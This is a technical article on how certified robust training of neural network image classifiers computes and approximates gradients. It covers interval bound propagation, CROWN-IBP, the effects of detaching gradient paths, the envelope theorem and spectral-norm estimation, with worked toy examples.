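# Gradient approximations in certified robust training and their effect on optimisation

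## The certified loss and the paths its gradient can take

Certified robust training, part of the study of adversarial robustness, trains neural networks, mostly image classifiers, so that one can prove how they behave when the input changes slightly. At every training step, the program runs part of a proof procedure to compute a guaranteed bound on how badly the network could do under an allowed change. It then adjusts the network's weights to improve that bound, following the gradient, which is the list of derivatives of the training loss with respect to each weight. Many programs compute only part of this gradient because they hold some quantities fixed, replace an awkward derivative with a convenient one, or use operations that have no useful derivative. These gradient approximations can lead training to a different network even when every bound is computed correctly.

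### What a certificate proves

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a network misclassify it. In the standard setting, an adversary may change each input coordinate, such as a pixel value, by at most ε, the perturbation radius. The usual attack for finding such changes is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes gradient steps that increase the loss and clips the result back into the allowed range.

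A failed attack proves little about a network's robustness. *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification*, by Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, shows this with a handwritten eight at ε = 0.1. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst perturbation that PGD found with 200 iterations and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that the network classified as a two.

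A classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and the margin against a wrong class is the true class's logit minus the wrong one's. A certificate is a proof that every margin stays positive for every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Finding the smallest margin exactly is NP-complete, as De Palma (2026) recalls in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Complete verifiers attempt it by splitting the problem into cases, while incomplete verifiers compute a lower bound on each margin, which takes less computation. If all these bounds are positive, they form a certificate. A negative bound is inconclusive because the network may still be robust and the bound loose.

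Attacks and bounds can both supply a training loss. The quantity one would like to minimise is the worst-case loss, the largest loss over all allowed perturbations, and it sits between two things that a program can compute:

loss at the attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ L(−m, y)

Here L is the classification loss, y is the true label, and m is the list of lower bounds on the margins, with a zero for the true class. The right-hand inequality holds for cross-entropy, the usual loss, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits and rises whenever a wrong class's logit rises. The right-hand side is the certified loss, which *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022) calls the certified robust loss and other papers call the verified loss.

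Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, prefer minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss because this limits how large that loss can be, whereas minimising a lower bound can leave a bad perturbation that the attack missed. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, trained the same architecture both ways on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at ε = 2/255. The PGD-trained network withstood strong attacks on 72.41% of test images, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained on interval bounds reached 55.99% certified accuracy, but its ordinary accuracy was 67.49%, compared with 88.67% for the PGD-trained network.

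### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest bound in common use is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron, layer by layer. For an affine layer, meaning a weight matrix W and a bias b, it is convenient to carry the centre μ and radius r of each interval:

μ′ = Wμ + b  and  r′ = |W| r

l = μ′ − r′  and  u = μ′ + r′

The bars denote the absolute value of each weight, since a negative weight widens an interval as much as a positive one of the same size. The ReLU activation, max(0, z), never decreases as z increases, so its output interval runs from ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

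A made-up toy network shows the arithmetic. Its two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both equal 0.5, and ε = 0.5, so each can vary between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron receives z = 2x₁ − x₂. Its centre is 2 · 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and its radius is 2 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.5 = 1.5, which gives the interval [−1, 2]. The ReLU turns this into [0, 2]. The second hidden neuron receives x₁ + 1, which lies in [1, 2], an interval the ReLU does not change. The two neurons' outputs are h₁ and h₂, and the margin is h₂ − h₁ + 0.5. IBP combines the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁ and gets 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so IBP gives no certificate.

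Yet the network is robust, because its smallest true margin is 0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. IBP fails to certify this because it combines h₁ = 2, which requires x₁ = 1, with h₂ = 1, which requires x₁ = 0. Interval arithmetic does not account for the two neurons sharing an input. With two classes, the cross-entropy at margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), so the loss on the clean input is 0.20, the worst-case loss is 0.47 and the certified loss is 0.97.

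Gowal and colleagues explain that training on such a loose bound can work because the weights adapt to it. Under the right loss and schedule, the network becomes one on which interval arithmetic is tight. Zhang and colleagues found that this adaptation can be specific to IBP. They used IBP to train a small network on the MNIST handwritten digits at ε = 0.3, and IBP certified 89.32% of the test set. A linear-relaxation verifier, typically the much tighter tool, certified only 34.74% on the same weights. The bound in the loss therefore measures robustness and also, through its gradient, shapes the network to suit it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, still describe the best current methods as relying on IBP, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as central to all recent leading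 methods.

### Two lines around an unstable ReLU

A ReLU neuron is unstable when l < 0 < u, so that it may be on or off depending on the perturbation. The first neuron in the toy network is unstable and the second is stable. A stable neuron is already linear over its interval. Linear relaxation encloses an unstable one between two straight lines:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · z − ul/(u − l),  with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1

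The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the interval, so l and u determine its slope, u/(u − l). For the interval [−1, 2], the line is (2/3)z + 2/3. (Zhang and colleagues give the correct formula in their main text, but their appendix omits the minus sign from the intercept, which would put the line below the ReLU at z = u.) The lower line's slope, α, is free. CROWN, the verifier that Zhang and colleagues build on, sets α to 1 when u > |l| and to 0 otherwise, which keeps the relaxation error small.

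Once the lines are in place, a backward linear pass computes the final bound. It starts from the margin, written as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. The pass replaces each neuron's output with its lower line if its coefficient is positive and its upper line if negative. This gives a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the pass repeats the substitution until only the inputs remain. Setting each input to its lowest value if its coefficient is positive, and to its highest if negative, then gives the minimum over the input box.

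In the toy network h₁ has a negative coefficient, so the upper line replaces it:

margin ≥ (x₁ + 1) − [(2/3)(2x₁ − x₂) + 2/3] + 0.5 = −x₁/3 + 2x₂/3 + 5/6

The minimum is 0.5, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. This is the true value, and it gives a certificate where IBP gave none, because both neurons are now functions of the same x₁.

Every line depends on l and u, the neuron's intermediate bounds. CROWN computes these with a separate backward pass for each hidden layer, which is too slow for training large networks. Zhang and colleagues' CROWN-IBP takes the intermediate bounds from IBP and runs only one backward pass, for the output margins. In their timings on single models, this mostly took 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as plain IBP.

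Write p for the IBP bound on the margins and q for the linear one. The CROWN-IBP objective is then

κ · L(clean input) + (1 − κ) · L(−[(1 − β)p + βq], y)

The weight κ sets how much the ordinary loss on the clean input counts, and β sets the weight of the linear bound in the second term. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the second term is a certified loss for every β between 0 and 1. In the toy network, β = 0.5 gives a margin bound of exactly 0 and a certified loss of 0.69.

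Zhang and colleagues usually lower β from 1 to 0, so that the tighter linear bound stabilises the early epochs and IBP replaces it later. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, they keep β at 1 throughout. The name "CROWN-IBP" can therefore be misleading. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) distinguishes training on the CROWN-IBP relaxation, with β fixed at 1, from the CROWN-IBP defence, in which β falls to 0. A gradient choice that affects only q has no effect once β reaches 0.

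Under the perturbation schedule, the perturbation radius ε also changes during training. It starts at zero, where the certified loss equals the ordinary loss, and increases to its target over a ramp-up period. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual start necessary, and κ and β usually change over the same epochs.

### Automatic differentiation and detaching

Training libraries compute gradients by automatic differentiation. The library records each elementary operation as the program computes the loss. It then works backwards from the loss, multiplying the derivatives along each chain of operations, called a gradient path, and adding the products for all paths that lead to the same weight. Detaching a quantity makes the library treat it as a constant during the backward stage, which removes every path through it.

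The toy network gives a two-line example, worked out here from the formulas above. Let w stand for the weight of 2 in z = 2x₁ − x₂. For positive w the intermediate bounds are l = −1 and u = w, so the slope and the intercept of the upper line happen to share one value, a. Near w = 2 the linear bound q is

    a = w / (w + 1)
    q = 2.5 − a·w − a

At w = 2 this gives a = 2/3 and q = 0.5. The weight affects q along two paths. The direct path, through the w in the second line, contributes −a = −2/3 to the derivative of q with respect to w. The path through a contributes −(w + 1) · 1/(w + 1)² = −1/3, so the full derivative is −1. If the program detaches a, the second path disappears and the derivative becomes −2/3.

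The value of q is 0.5 either way, so the certificate is equally valid, but the next weight differs. With a step size of 0.1, a step to raise q moves w to 1.90 with the full gradient and to about 1.93 with the detached one. The two updates have the same direction here because there is only one weight. With many weights, detaching shrinks some derivatives more than others and can reverse the sign of some, so the update may point in a different direction.

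Even when a is detached, the program has to recompute it from the new intermediate bounds after each update. If w rose to 2.1 and the program kept the old line, the line would give 2.07 at z = 2.1, which is below the ReLU's true value, so the resulting bound would no longer be guaranteed to hold.

### From the weights to the loss

The first path runs through the weights that the final bound uses directly: W and |W| in the interval formulas, and the matrices that the backward linear pass multiplies together. The derivatives along this path exist except at isolated kinks, such as a weight of exactly zero, where libraries use a conventional value. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) likewise describes IBP as subdifferentiable in the network's parameters. Zhang and colleagues describe IBP as an ordinary ReLU network, as deep as the original, with x − ε and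 x + ε as its two inputs, which any library can differentiate without special treatment. Training has to keep this path because it carries the main signal.

The gradient can also pass through the intermediate bounds, which set the slopes and intercepts of a linear relaxation. These slopes and intercepts have well-behaved derivatives as long as the neuron stays clearly unstable. The derivative of the upper slope is −l/(u − l)² with respect to u and u/(u − l)² with respect to l, which are 1/9 and 2/9 in the toy network. A program can keep this path or detach it. Zhang and colleagues describe the forward computation but don't say which they do, and experiments are needed to find out how the choice affects certified accuracy.

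Detaching the intermediate bounds has a different effect in plain IBP. There the toy network's bound is p = 1.5 − u with u = w, and w appears nowhere else, so detaching u changes the derivative with respect to w from −1 to zero. In general, the earlier layers of an IBP-trained network affect the certified loss only through intermediate bounds, so detaching these bounds would stop the certified loss from training those layers. In CROWN-IBP, the earlier weights also enter the backward pass directly, so the certified loss can still train them when the intermediate bounds are detached.

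The number of neurons involved can be small. Mao and colleagues used IBP bounds to classify neurons in CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255, and found that 1.69% were unstable at the end of CROWN-IBP training. This is weak evidence about the ramp-up, when the linear bound is usually weighted most heavily.

Computing the bound also involves discrete choices: whether a neuron is active, inactive or unstable, whether its lower slope is 0 or 1, which line to substitute, and which end of each input interval to use. Each choice is a step function of the weights, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the switch. Detaching it therefore does not change the gradient, because automatic differentiation already follows only the branch that the forward computation took.

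Most of these switches do little harm, because the two branches give the same bound at the moment of switching. The exception is the choice of lower slope, which can make the bound jump. Suppose the final bound is the lower bound of a single unstable ReLU with l = −1. At u = 0.99, CROWN's rule picks slope 0 and the bound is 0, but at u = 1.01 it picks slope 1 and the bound is −1. The gradient on either side does not reflect this drop. IBP gives 0 in both cases, so a linear relaxation is not tighter than IBP on every network. De Palma attributes the success of the loosest relaxations in training to their relative smoothness and continuity.

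Some methods combine PGD attacks with bounds. For example, MTL-IBP trains on a weighted sum of the loss at an attacked input and the IBP loss, while SABR runs IBP only on a small box around an attacked input. PGD searches for an input that increases the network's loss, so the attacked input depends on the weights, and in principle the gradient can also flow through the attack. However, PGD steps usually use only the sign of the input gradient, and the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Programs can detach the attacked input and still differentiate the loss at that input with respect to the weights.

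TAPS bounds the first part of the network with IBP, then attacks the second part inside the resulting box. The box's bounds depend on the first part's weights, so simply detaching the attack point would stop the gradient of the TAPS loss from reaching those layers.

The last path runs through batch normalisation, a layer that shifts and rescales each neuron's values using their mean and variance over the current batch. According to Mao and colleagues, best practice is to compute these statistics from the clean inputs and reuse them for the IBP bounds. The statistics depend on the weights of earlier layers and have ordinary derivatives, provided the variance is not zero. If a program keeps this path, the gradient of one image's certified loss also flows through the clean activations of every other image in the batch. Detaching the statistics removes the path and treats the rescaling as a fixed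 affine layer.

Mao and colleagues found published implementations that also computed the forward values of batch normalisation incorrectly. The statistics changed more than once before a single weight update, because the PGD attack and the robust loss used long-run averages while the clean loss used the current batch, so the two losses were computed on slightly different networks. Mao and colleagues' library sets the statistics once per batch. They also retuned other settings that this fix made available, and they state that the two effects cannot be fully separated. Their reported gain in certified accuracy therefore does not isolate the effect of the fix, let alone that of keeping or detaching the statistics.

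## Exact gradients, and omissions that keep them exact

Plain IBP is the baseline for every gradient choice because automatic differentiation can compute the exact gradient of its loss. A shortcut that skips a path in the gradient computation still gives the exact gradient when the path runs through the solution of an optimisation problem, such as the search for the worst attack. If the path runs through a quantity computed by a fixed rule, the gradient is generally inexact.

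### IBP as a network with two inputs

IBP training amounts to ordinary training of a different network, as Zhang and colleagues point out. To see this, split a weight matrix into its positive and negative entries, W = W⁺ + W⁻. The interval formulas for an affine layer become

l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b  and  u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

and a ReLU follows each of them. This gives the two-input ReLU network described earlier, with two units for every neuron, one per limit. Its outputs are the lower bounds on the margins, and its cross-entropy loss on the negated outputs is the certified loss. Because the true class's entry is always zero, the augmented network picks the true class exactly when all the other margin bounds are positive. A classification error of the augmented network is therefore a missing certificate for the original one.

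The augmented network differs from an ordinary one in that its weights are tied. Each original weight w appears twice, and its sign decides which limits it connects. Let G_l and G_u be the derivatives of the loss with respect to a neuron's lower and upper limits, and let [l, u] be the interval that enters the neuron through w. Then

dL/dw = G_l · l + G_u · u  for w > 0

dL/dw = G_l · u + G_u · l  for w < 0

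The two expressions differ by (G_u − G_l)(u − l), so the derivative is undefined at w = 0 unless this product is zero. Widening an interval can never lower the IBP loss, so G_u is never negative and G_l is never positive. The jump at zero therefore always has the same sign, and it acts like an L1 penalty, pulling the weight towards zero with a force that does not fade as the weight shrinks. The derivative is also undefined when l′ or u′ is exactly zero, where the ReLU has its kink.

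Randomly initialised weights are almost never exactly at these points, but weights that a pruning method has set to zero are at one of them. PyTorch, a common training library, takes the derivative of |w| to be zero at w = 0, which gives the average of the two expressions above.

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this simple structure explains why IBP often trains better than much tighter relaxations. They contrast it with the network that computes Wong and Kolter's linear-relaxation bound, which sometimes needs non-differentiable indicator functions to sort neurons into active, inactive and unstable. As evidence, they trained a small MNIST network while raising ε from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. With a linear-relaxation method, the norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and it began to shrink near ε = 0.2 while the share of uncertified images climbed. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept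 growing and the uncertified share rose little. But CROWN-IBP's backward pass sorts neurons with the same indicators, so the indicators alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

### A convergence proof for IBP training

An exact gradient does not guarantee that training succeeds. Wang, Shi and colleagues, in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give conditions under which it does for plain IBP. Their network has one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons and computes

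f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ a_r · ReLU(w_r · x)

Each output weight a_r is fixed at +1 or −1, chosen at random. Training adjusts only the hidden weights w_r, which start at values drawn from a standard Gaussian. The n training images have d pixels each and fall into two classes, and the loss is logistic (two-class cross-entropy). The radius ε stays constant. Training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

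Wang and colleagues conclude that if ε is small enough and k large enough, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random initialisation, training reaches a point where IBP certifies every training image. IBP never overstates robustness, so the network is robust on all of them.

The proof follows the IBP margin bounds p₁, …, pₙ of the training images. Under gradient flow they change according to

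dp_i/dt = Σ_j H_ij · g_j,  with g_j = 1/(1 + e^(p_j))

Here g_j is the steepness of the loss at image j, and H_ij is the inner product of the gradients of p_i and p_j with respect to the hidden weights. If the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix H is positive, progress on some images cannot fully cancel progress on the others.

Wang and colleagues first show that H starts with this property. Its expected value at initialisation has a smallest eigenvalue λ₀ > 0, provided that no allowed perturbations make two training images parallel as vectors. A wide enough network starts close to this expected value. They then show that H keeps the property as long as each w_r stays within some distance R of its start, because few neurons then switch on or off. IBP complicates this step. In ordinary training, a neuron switches when w_r · x crosses zero, but here the switch depends on w_r · x plus or minus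 ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Controlling the extra term needs a limit on ε. Within the distance R, the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, and the total loss L therefore satisfies

dL/dt ≤ −(λ₀/2) · Σ g_i²

From here Wang and colleagues derive a linear convergence rate, in which the loss shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. Their proof is wrong to replace each g_i² with g_i, because g_i lies between 0 and 1, so g_i² is smaller than g_i and the inequality goes in the opposite direction from the one they need. The logistic loss eventually falls more slowly than this. With one image and a constant H, the bound p grows like log t and the loss falls like 1/t.

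The main conclusion holds without the linear rate. While at least one training image lacks a certificate, that image's p_i is at most 0 and its g_i is at least 1/2, so the loss falls at a rate of at least λ₀/8. The loss cannot go below zero, so the total time during which any training image lacks a certificate is at most 8L(0)/λ₀.

It remains to check that the weights stay within R for that long. At time t they have moved by an amount of order nt/√k, so the time available grows with √k. However, the initial loss has a part of order n√k·dε/δ, which grows with √k as well. Extra width therefore cannot make up for a large ε. Leaving out constants, the proof's final inequality requires

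ε < δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5 · n⁴)

√k > d^1.5 · n⁴ / (δ²λ₀² − ε · d^2.5 · n⁴)

together with the limit on ε from the switching step. (The printed theorem has n³ in the first condition and a plus sign in the second, which would let a larger ε reduce the required width.)

These conditions are extremely strict. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and λ₀ cannot exceed about d, so even for 100 images the first condition requires ε to be below about 10⁻⁹, ignoring constants.

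Wang and colleagues also trained such networks to separate the digits 2 and 5, with ε fixed for all 70 epochs. At ε = 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far from zero even with 80,000 hidden neurons. At larger ε, it approached 50%, the error of random guessing. Practical training does much better. Zhang and colleagues trained a deeper network on all ten digits with plain IBP and failed to certify only 8.47% of test images at ε = 0.3. The theorem does not cover the ramp-up, deeper network or finite step sizes used in their run. It also assumes the complete IBP gradient, so it gives no guarantee for linear relaxations or for training with detached paths.

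### When the path through an optimiser drops out

Many training losses contain an inner optimisation. The program first finds the best value of some variable s, then computes the loss from it. Write

φ(θ) = max over s in S of g(θ, s)

where θ stands for the weights. The best s depends on θ, so the chain rule has a direct path through θ and an indirect path through s. The envelope theorem, which for a maximum is also known as Danskin's theorem, gives conditions under which the indirect path contributes nothing.

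Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the version that adversarial training relies on. The set S must be compact and must not depend on θ. For every s, the function g must be differentiable in θ, and this gradient must vary continuously with θ and s. If exactly one value s* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, s*)

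with s* held constant on the right-hand side. A program can therefore detach s* and still get the exact gradient.

When s* lies inside S, the reason is simple. The derivative of g with respect to s is zero at an interior maximum, so a small shift in s* does not change the value to first order. A more general argument also covers maxima on the boundary. Let s′ be the best choice at nearby weights θ′. Since s* can do no better than s′ at θ′, and s′ no better than s* at θ,

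g(θ′, s*) − g(θ, s*) ≤ φ(θ′) − φ(θ) ≤ g(θ′, s′) − g(θ, s′)

As θ′ approaches θ, s′ approaches s*, and the two outer expressions approach the same slope. The argument does not require differentiating s*. It works for a minimum too, with the inequalities reversed.

IBP's own derivative is a simple example of this. An interval's upper limit is the neuron's largest value over the box of its inputs, which occurs at a corner of the box. The signs of the weights determine which corner, and automatic differentiation holds those signs fixed. When a weight w is 0, two corners give the same maximum, so the derivative is undefined there.

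### Attack points

In adversarial training, Madry and colleagues use PGD to search the box S of allowed perturbations s for the worst one, then differentiate the loss at the attacked input, treating that input as constant. ReLU kinks violate the smoothness condition, but Madry and colleagues argue that training will practically never hit one exactly.

A more serious gap is that PGD finds local maxima and is not guaranteed to reach the global one. Madry and colleagues reply that the theorem still applies to a smaller set of perturbations on which the local maximum is also the global one. The gradient is then exact for a loss that ignores all other perturbations. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner search is inexact, but that adversarial training works well in practice. *Optimization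 and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that an attack far from optimal can give a misleading gradient, and that people usually stop the search early.

Madry and colleagues showed how much the inner search matters. They trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on attacks that take a single signed gradient step, with ε = 8/255. It classified 95.1% of test images correctly under such attacks and 0.0% under PGD. The same architecture trained on PGD attacks reached 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The one-step search had found the wrong attack points, although the gradient was correct for each point it found.

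When several perturbations tie for the worst-case loss, stepping against the gradient at one of them can raise that loss, even if the search is perfect. Madry and colleagues claimed that such a step lowers the worst-case loss at any worst-case perturbation. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) refutes this with a counterexample in which the loss rises whatever the learning rate.

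The same effect occurs in a made-up case with two weights, a and b, where two perturbations give the losses 2a + b and −a + b. At a = b = 0 both losses are zero, so both perturbations are worst cases. The gradient of the first loss is (2, 1), and a step against it with a step size of 0.1 gives a = −0.2 and b = −0.1. The first loss falls to −0.5, but the second rises to 0.1, and so does the worst-case loss. Lowering b alone to −0.1 would have reduced both losses. A near-tie can also lead to a higher worst-case loss when the step is large. If the second loss had started 0.05 lower, the worst-case loss would still have risen to 0.05.

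When maximisers tie, φ changes in a given direction at the largest of their individual rates, so a safe step must account for all of them. Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction, which *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes as approximating the steepest direction from a finite set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training in the early stages and was more stable. But PGD training did better on networks that combine ReLU with batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. The theoretical failure is real, but these results do not show that it limits ordinary adversarial training.

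Like a tie or a poor search, running IBP on a small box around an attacked input falls outside the theorem's scope. The attack chooses the box's centre to maximise the loss at that point, not the bound over the box, so the theorem doesn't justify detaching the centre.

### Optimised slopes and dual variables

A verifier can search for the lower slope α that gives the highest margin bound, instead of setting α by CROWN's rule. Dual verifiers similarly search over dual variables, which are multipliers on the equations that connect one layer to the next. Any admissible choice of these variables gives a valid bound, so the search affects only how tight the bound is.

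If the search reaches the unique best α, the program can detach α without changing the gradient. The intermediate bounds must stay attached because the margin bound depends on them and they depend on the weights.

Detaching is safer for slopes than for attacks because the search over slopes and training both try to raise the margin bound, whereas an attack raises the loss that training tries to lower. Suppose several values of α tie for the best bound. A small training step that raises the bound for one of them, with that α held constant, also raises the best bound, because the best bound is at least as high as the bound for any α. Ties therefore cannot cause the harm that they can cause in adversarial training.

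Stopping the search for α early also does less harm than stopping an attack early. A poor α still gives a valid, though looser, margin bound, and detaching α gives the exact gradient of that bound. Training therefore lowers an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas training on an unfinished attack lowers only a lower bound.

Optimising the slope also removes the jumps that CROWN's rule can cause. In the earlier example of a single ReLU with l = −1, optimising α would give α = 0 on both sides of the switch, so the bound would stay at 0.

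Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues used a related method in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (2018), training a second network alongside the classifier to supply the dual variables. Zhang and colleagues list this method as leaving 4.44% of MNIST test images uncertified at ε = 0.1, compared with 2.92% for the IBP training of Gowal and colleagues. The methods differ in far more than their gradients, so this comparison does not show the effect of detaching the dual variables.

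### Singular vectors and Lipschitz bounds

Another family of methods certifies robustness through a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that the network's output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. If a margin exceeds √2·K·ε, no perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change the prediction. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the weight matrices gives a valid K for a ReLU network. The spectral norm of W is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector:

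‖W‖ = max of uᵀWv over unit vectors u and v

The best u and v are the top singular vectors of W. Programs usually approximate them by power iteration, which multiplies v by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses norm estimates of this kind to train certifiable classifiers.

The set of unit vectors does not depend on W, so the envelope theorem applies. At the exact singular vectors, the gradient of the norm with respect to W is uvᵀ, with both vectors held constant. PyTorch's built-in spectral normalisation, which divides a weight matrix by its estimated norm, uses this shortcut. It runs the power iteration without recording gradients and then differentiates only uᵀWv. By default it runs one iteration per training step, starting from the previous step's vectors, which works well if the weights change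 slowly.

Before the iteration has converged, both the estimate and the gradient are wrong. Take W with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its norm is 2, the top singular vectors are both (1, 0), and the exact gradient has a 1 in the top-left entry and zeros in the other three. With the unconverged vector v = (0.8, 0.6), Wv is (1.6, 0.6), and its length gives an estimated norm of about 1.71. The detached gradient is then

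    0.75   0.56
    0.28   0.21

The gradient is now spread over all four entries. A small step against it lowers the true norm only three quarters as fast as a step against the exact gradient would, and it also changes weights that have no first-order effect on the norm. A worse starting vector can stop progress altogether. The vector (0, 1) is also a singular vector, so power iteration started there would stay there and return a norm of 1, and the gradient step would leave the larger singular value unchanged.

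An alternative is to differentiate through the power iteration. *Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) compares the two approaches for smooth inner problems with a unique solution in the interior. If the inner variable is off by e, the detached gradient's error is at most a constant times e. Differentiating through the iterations gives an error of at most r·e plus a constant times e², where r measures how far the derivative of the iterates is from converging. When gradient descent solves a strongly convex inner problem, e shrinks like κᵗ after t iterations, for some κ below 1. The detached gradient's error shrinks at the same rate, while the error from differentiating through the iterations shrinks like t·κ²ᵗ, almost twice as fast.

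The example with W shows the same pattern. In this table, the error is the square root of the summed squared errors of the four gradient entries.

| Power iterations | Vector v | Estimated norm | Error, detached | Error, path kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.800, 0.600) | 1.709 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| 1 | (0.983, 0.184) | 1.974 | 0.207 | 0.117 |
| 2 | (0.999, 0.047) | 1.998 | 0.052 | 0.014 |

With no iterations the two gradients agree, because v then does not depend on W. After two iterations the norm is almost right but the detached gradient is still off by about 5%, so an accurate norm is weak evidence that the gradient is accurate.

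According to Ablin and colleagues, differentiating through the iterations usually takes about as much computation as running them, and the program has to store every iterate. Running additional detached iterations often achieves the same accuracy with less memory.

Power iteration converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close, and training that keeps reducing the largest one tends to bring them together. At an exact tie the norm has no gradient, but the problem is milder than with attack points because, for fixed u and v, uᵀWv is linear in W and hence convex. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) states that in the convex case the gradient at any maximiser is a subgradient, the slope of a plane that touches the function and never rises above it. A subgradient step can still raise the norm briefly, but standard methods for convex functions converge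 with such steps if the step size shrinks suitably. This holds for the norm of a single matrix, but the loss of a whole network is not convex in its weights.

Power iteration approaches the true norm of W from below, because uᵀWv is at most that norm for any unit vectors u and v. Using an estimate of 1.71 when the true norm is 2 would make a one-layer network's certified radius 17% too large. A final certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the norm, whatever estimate was used in training.

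### Why quantities set by a rule are different

The theorem requires an exact solution to the inner problem, which must also optimise the same function that the outer loss uses. Ablin and colleagues consider the case where s minimises one function while the loss depends on another. The loss is then not stationary in s, so the detached gradient stays wrong however precisely the program solves the inner problem.

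CROWN's rule for the lower slope falls into this category. It minimises the relaxation error of one neuron, not the error of the final margin bound. Detaching that slope keeps the gradient exact only because the rule is a step function, so its derivative is zero away from the jump. If the slope varied smoothly, detaching it would make the gradient inexact.

The theorem does not cover the upper line, although this line also looks like the result of an optimisation, since it is the lowest line that stays above the ReLU over the whole interval. In the toy network of the previous section, the line az + a covers the interval from −1 to w, and the margin bound is q = 2.5 − aw − a. Lowering a raises q, so the best a is the smallest one that keeps the line above the ReLU at z = w. This requires aw + a ≥ w, or a ≥ w/(w + 1). The allowed set therefore changes with the weight, whereas the theorem requires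 S to be fixed. When w rises, the smallest allowed a rises too, which lowers q further. At w = 2 this effect adds −1/3 to the derivative, and detaching a removes that term.

A subtler mistake is to use the theorem to justify detaching intermediate bounds. In the toy network, u is the exact maximum of wx₁ − x₂ over the input box, attained at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. By the theorem, the program can hold this input constant while it differentiates u, which gives du/dw = x₁ = 1. Detaching u itself would remove this derivative.

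## Detaching the slopes and intermediate bounds of a linear relaxation

Detaching the intermediate bounds of a linear relaxation leaves the value of the final bound unchanged but removes part of its gradient. The size of the missing part depends on where zero lies in each neuron's interval. If the code detaches only the slope, the gradient also depends on which formula it uses for the intercept. Other shortcuts, such as taking the intermediate bounds from IBP, change the value of the final bound, and training can then use the exact gradient of the new bound.

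### The direct term and the terms through the intervals

Let q be the final lower bound on a margin and θ any weight. For each unstable neuron k, let l_k and u_k be its intermediate bounds. The chain rule gives

dq/dθ = ∂q/∂θ + Σ_k (∂q/∂l_k · dl_k/dθ + ∂q/∂u_k · du_k/dθ)

The direct term, ∂q/∂θ, treats every slope and intercept as a constant. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Zhu, Ni and colleagues, 2020) describes the relaxed network as a linear network in which an adversary perturbs the input and each unstable neuron, within limits set by l and u. The direct term is the gradient of that linear network with its slopes and limits held constant. Detaching the intermediate bounds removes the whole sum and leaves only this term.

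Stable neurons add nothing to the sum, because their slope is 0 or 1 whatever the exact values of l and u. In CROWN, an unstable neuron adds to it only where the backward pass substitutes the upper line, since the lower slope is also 0 or 1. Write the upper line as sz + t, with slope s = u/(u − l) and intercept t = −ul/(u − l). Then

∂s/∂u = −l/(u − l)²  and  ∂s/∂l = u/(u − l)²

∂t/∂u = l²/(u − l)²  and  ∂t/∂l = −u²/(u − l)²

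The slope's derivatives grow as the interval narrows. For an interval from −0.001 to 0.001, both equal 250, which looks like a reason to detach. But the slope multiplies z, and z is tiny in such an interval. Let z* be the neuron's value at the input that minimises the final bound, and let λ = (z* − l)/(u − l) be its position in the interval, from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end. The derivatives of the line's height at z* simplify to

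∂(sz* + t)/∂u = (1 − s)λ

∂(sz* + t)/∂l = −s(1 − λ)

Neither can exceed 1 in absolute value, however narrow the interval, so the growth cancels. A program must still guard against dividing by zero when l and u are equal.

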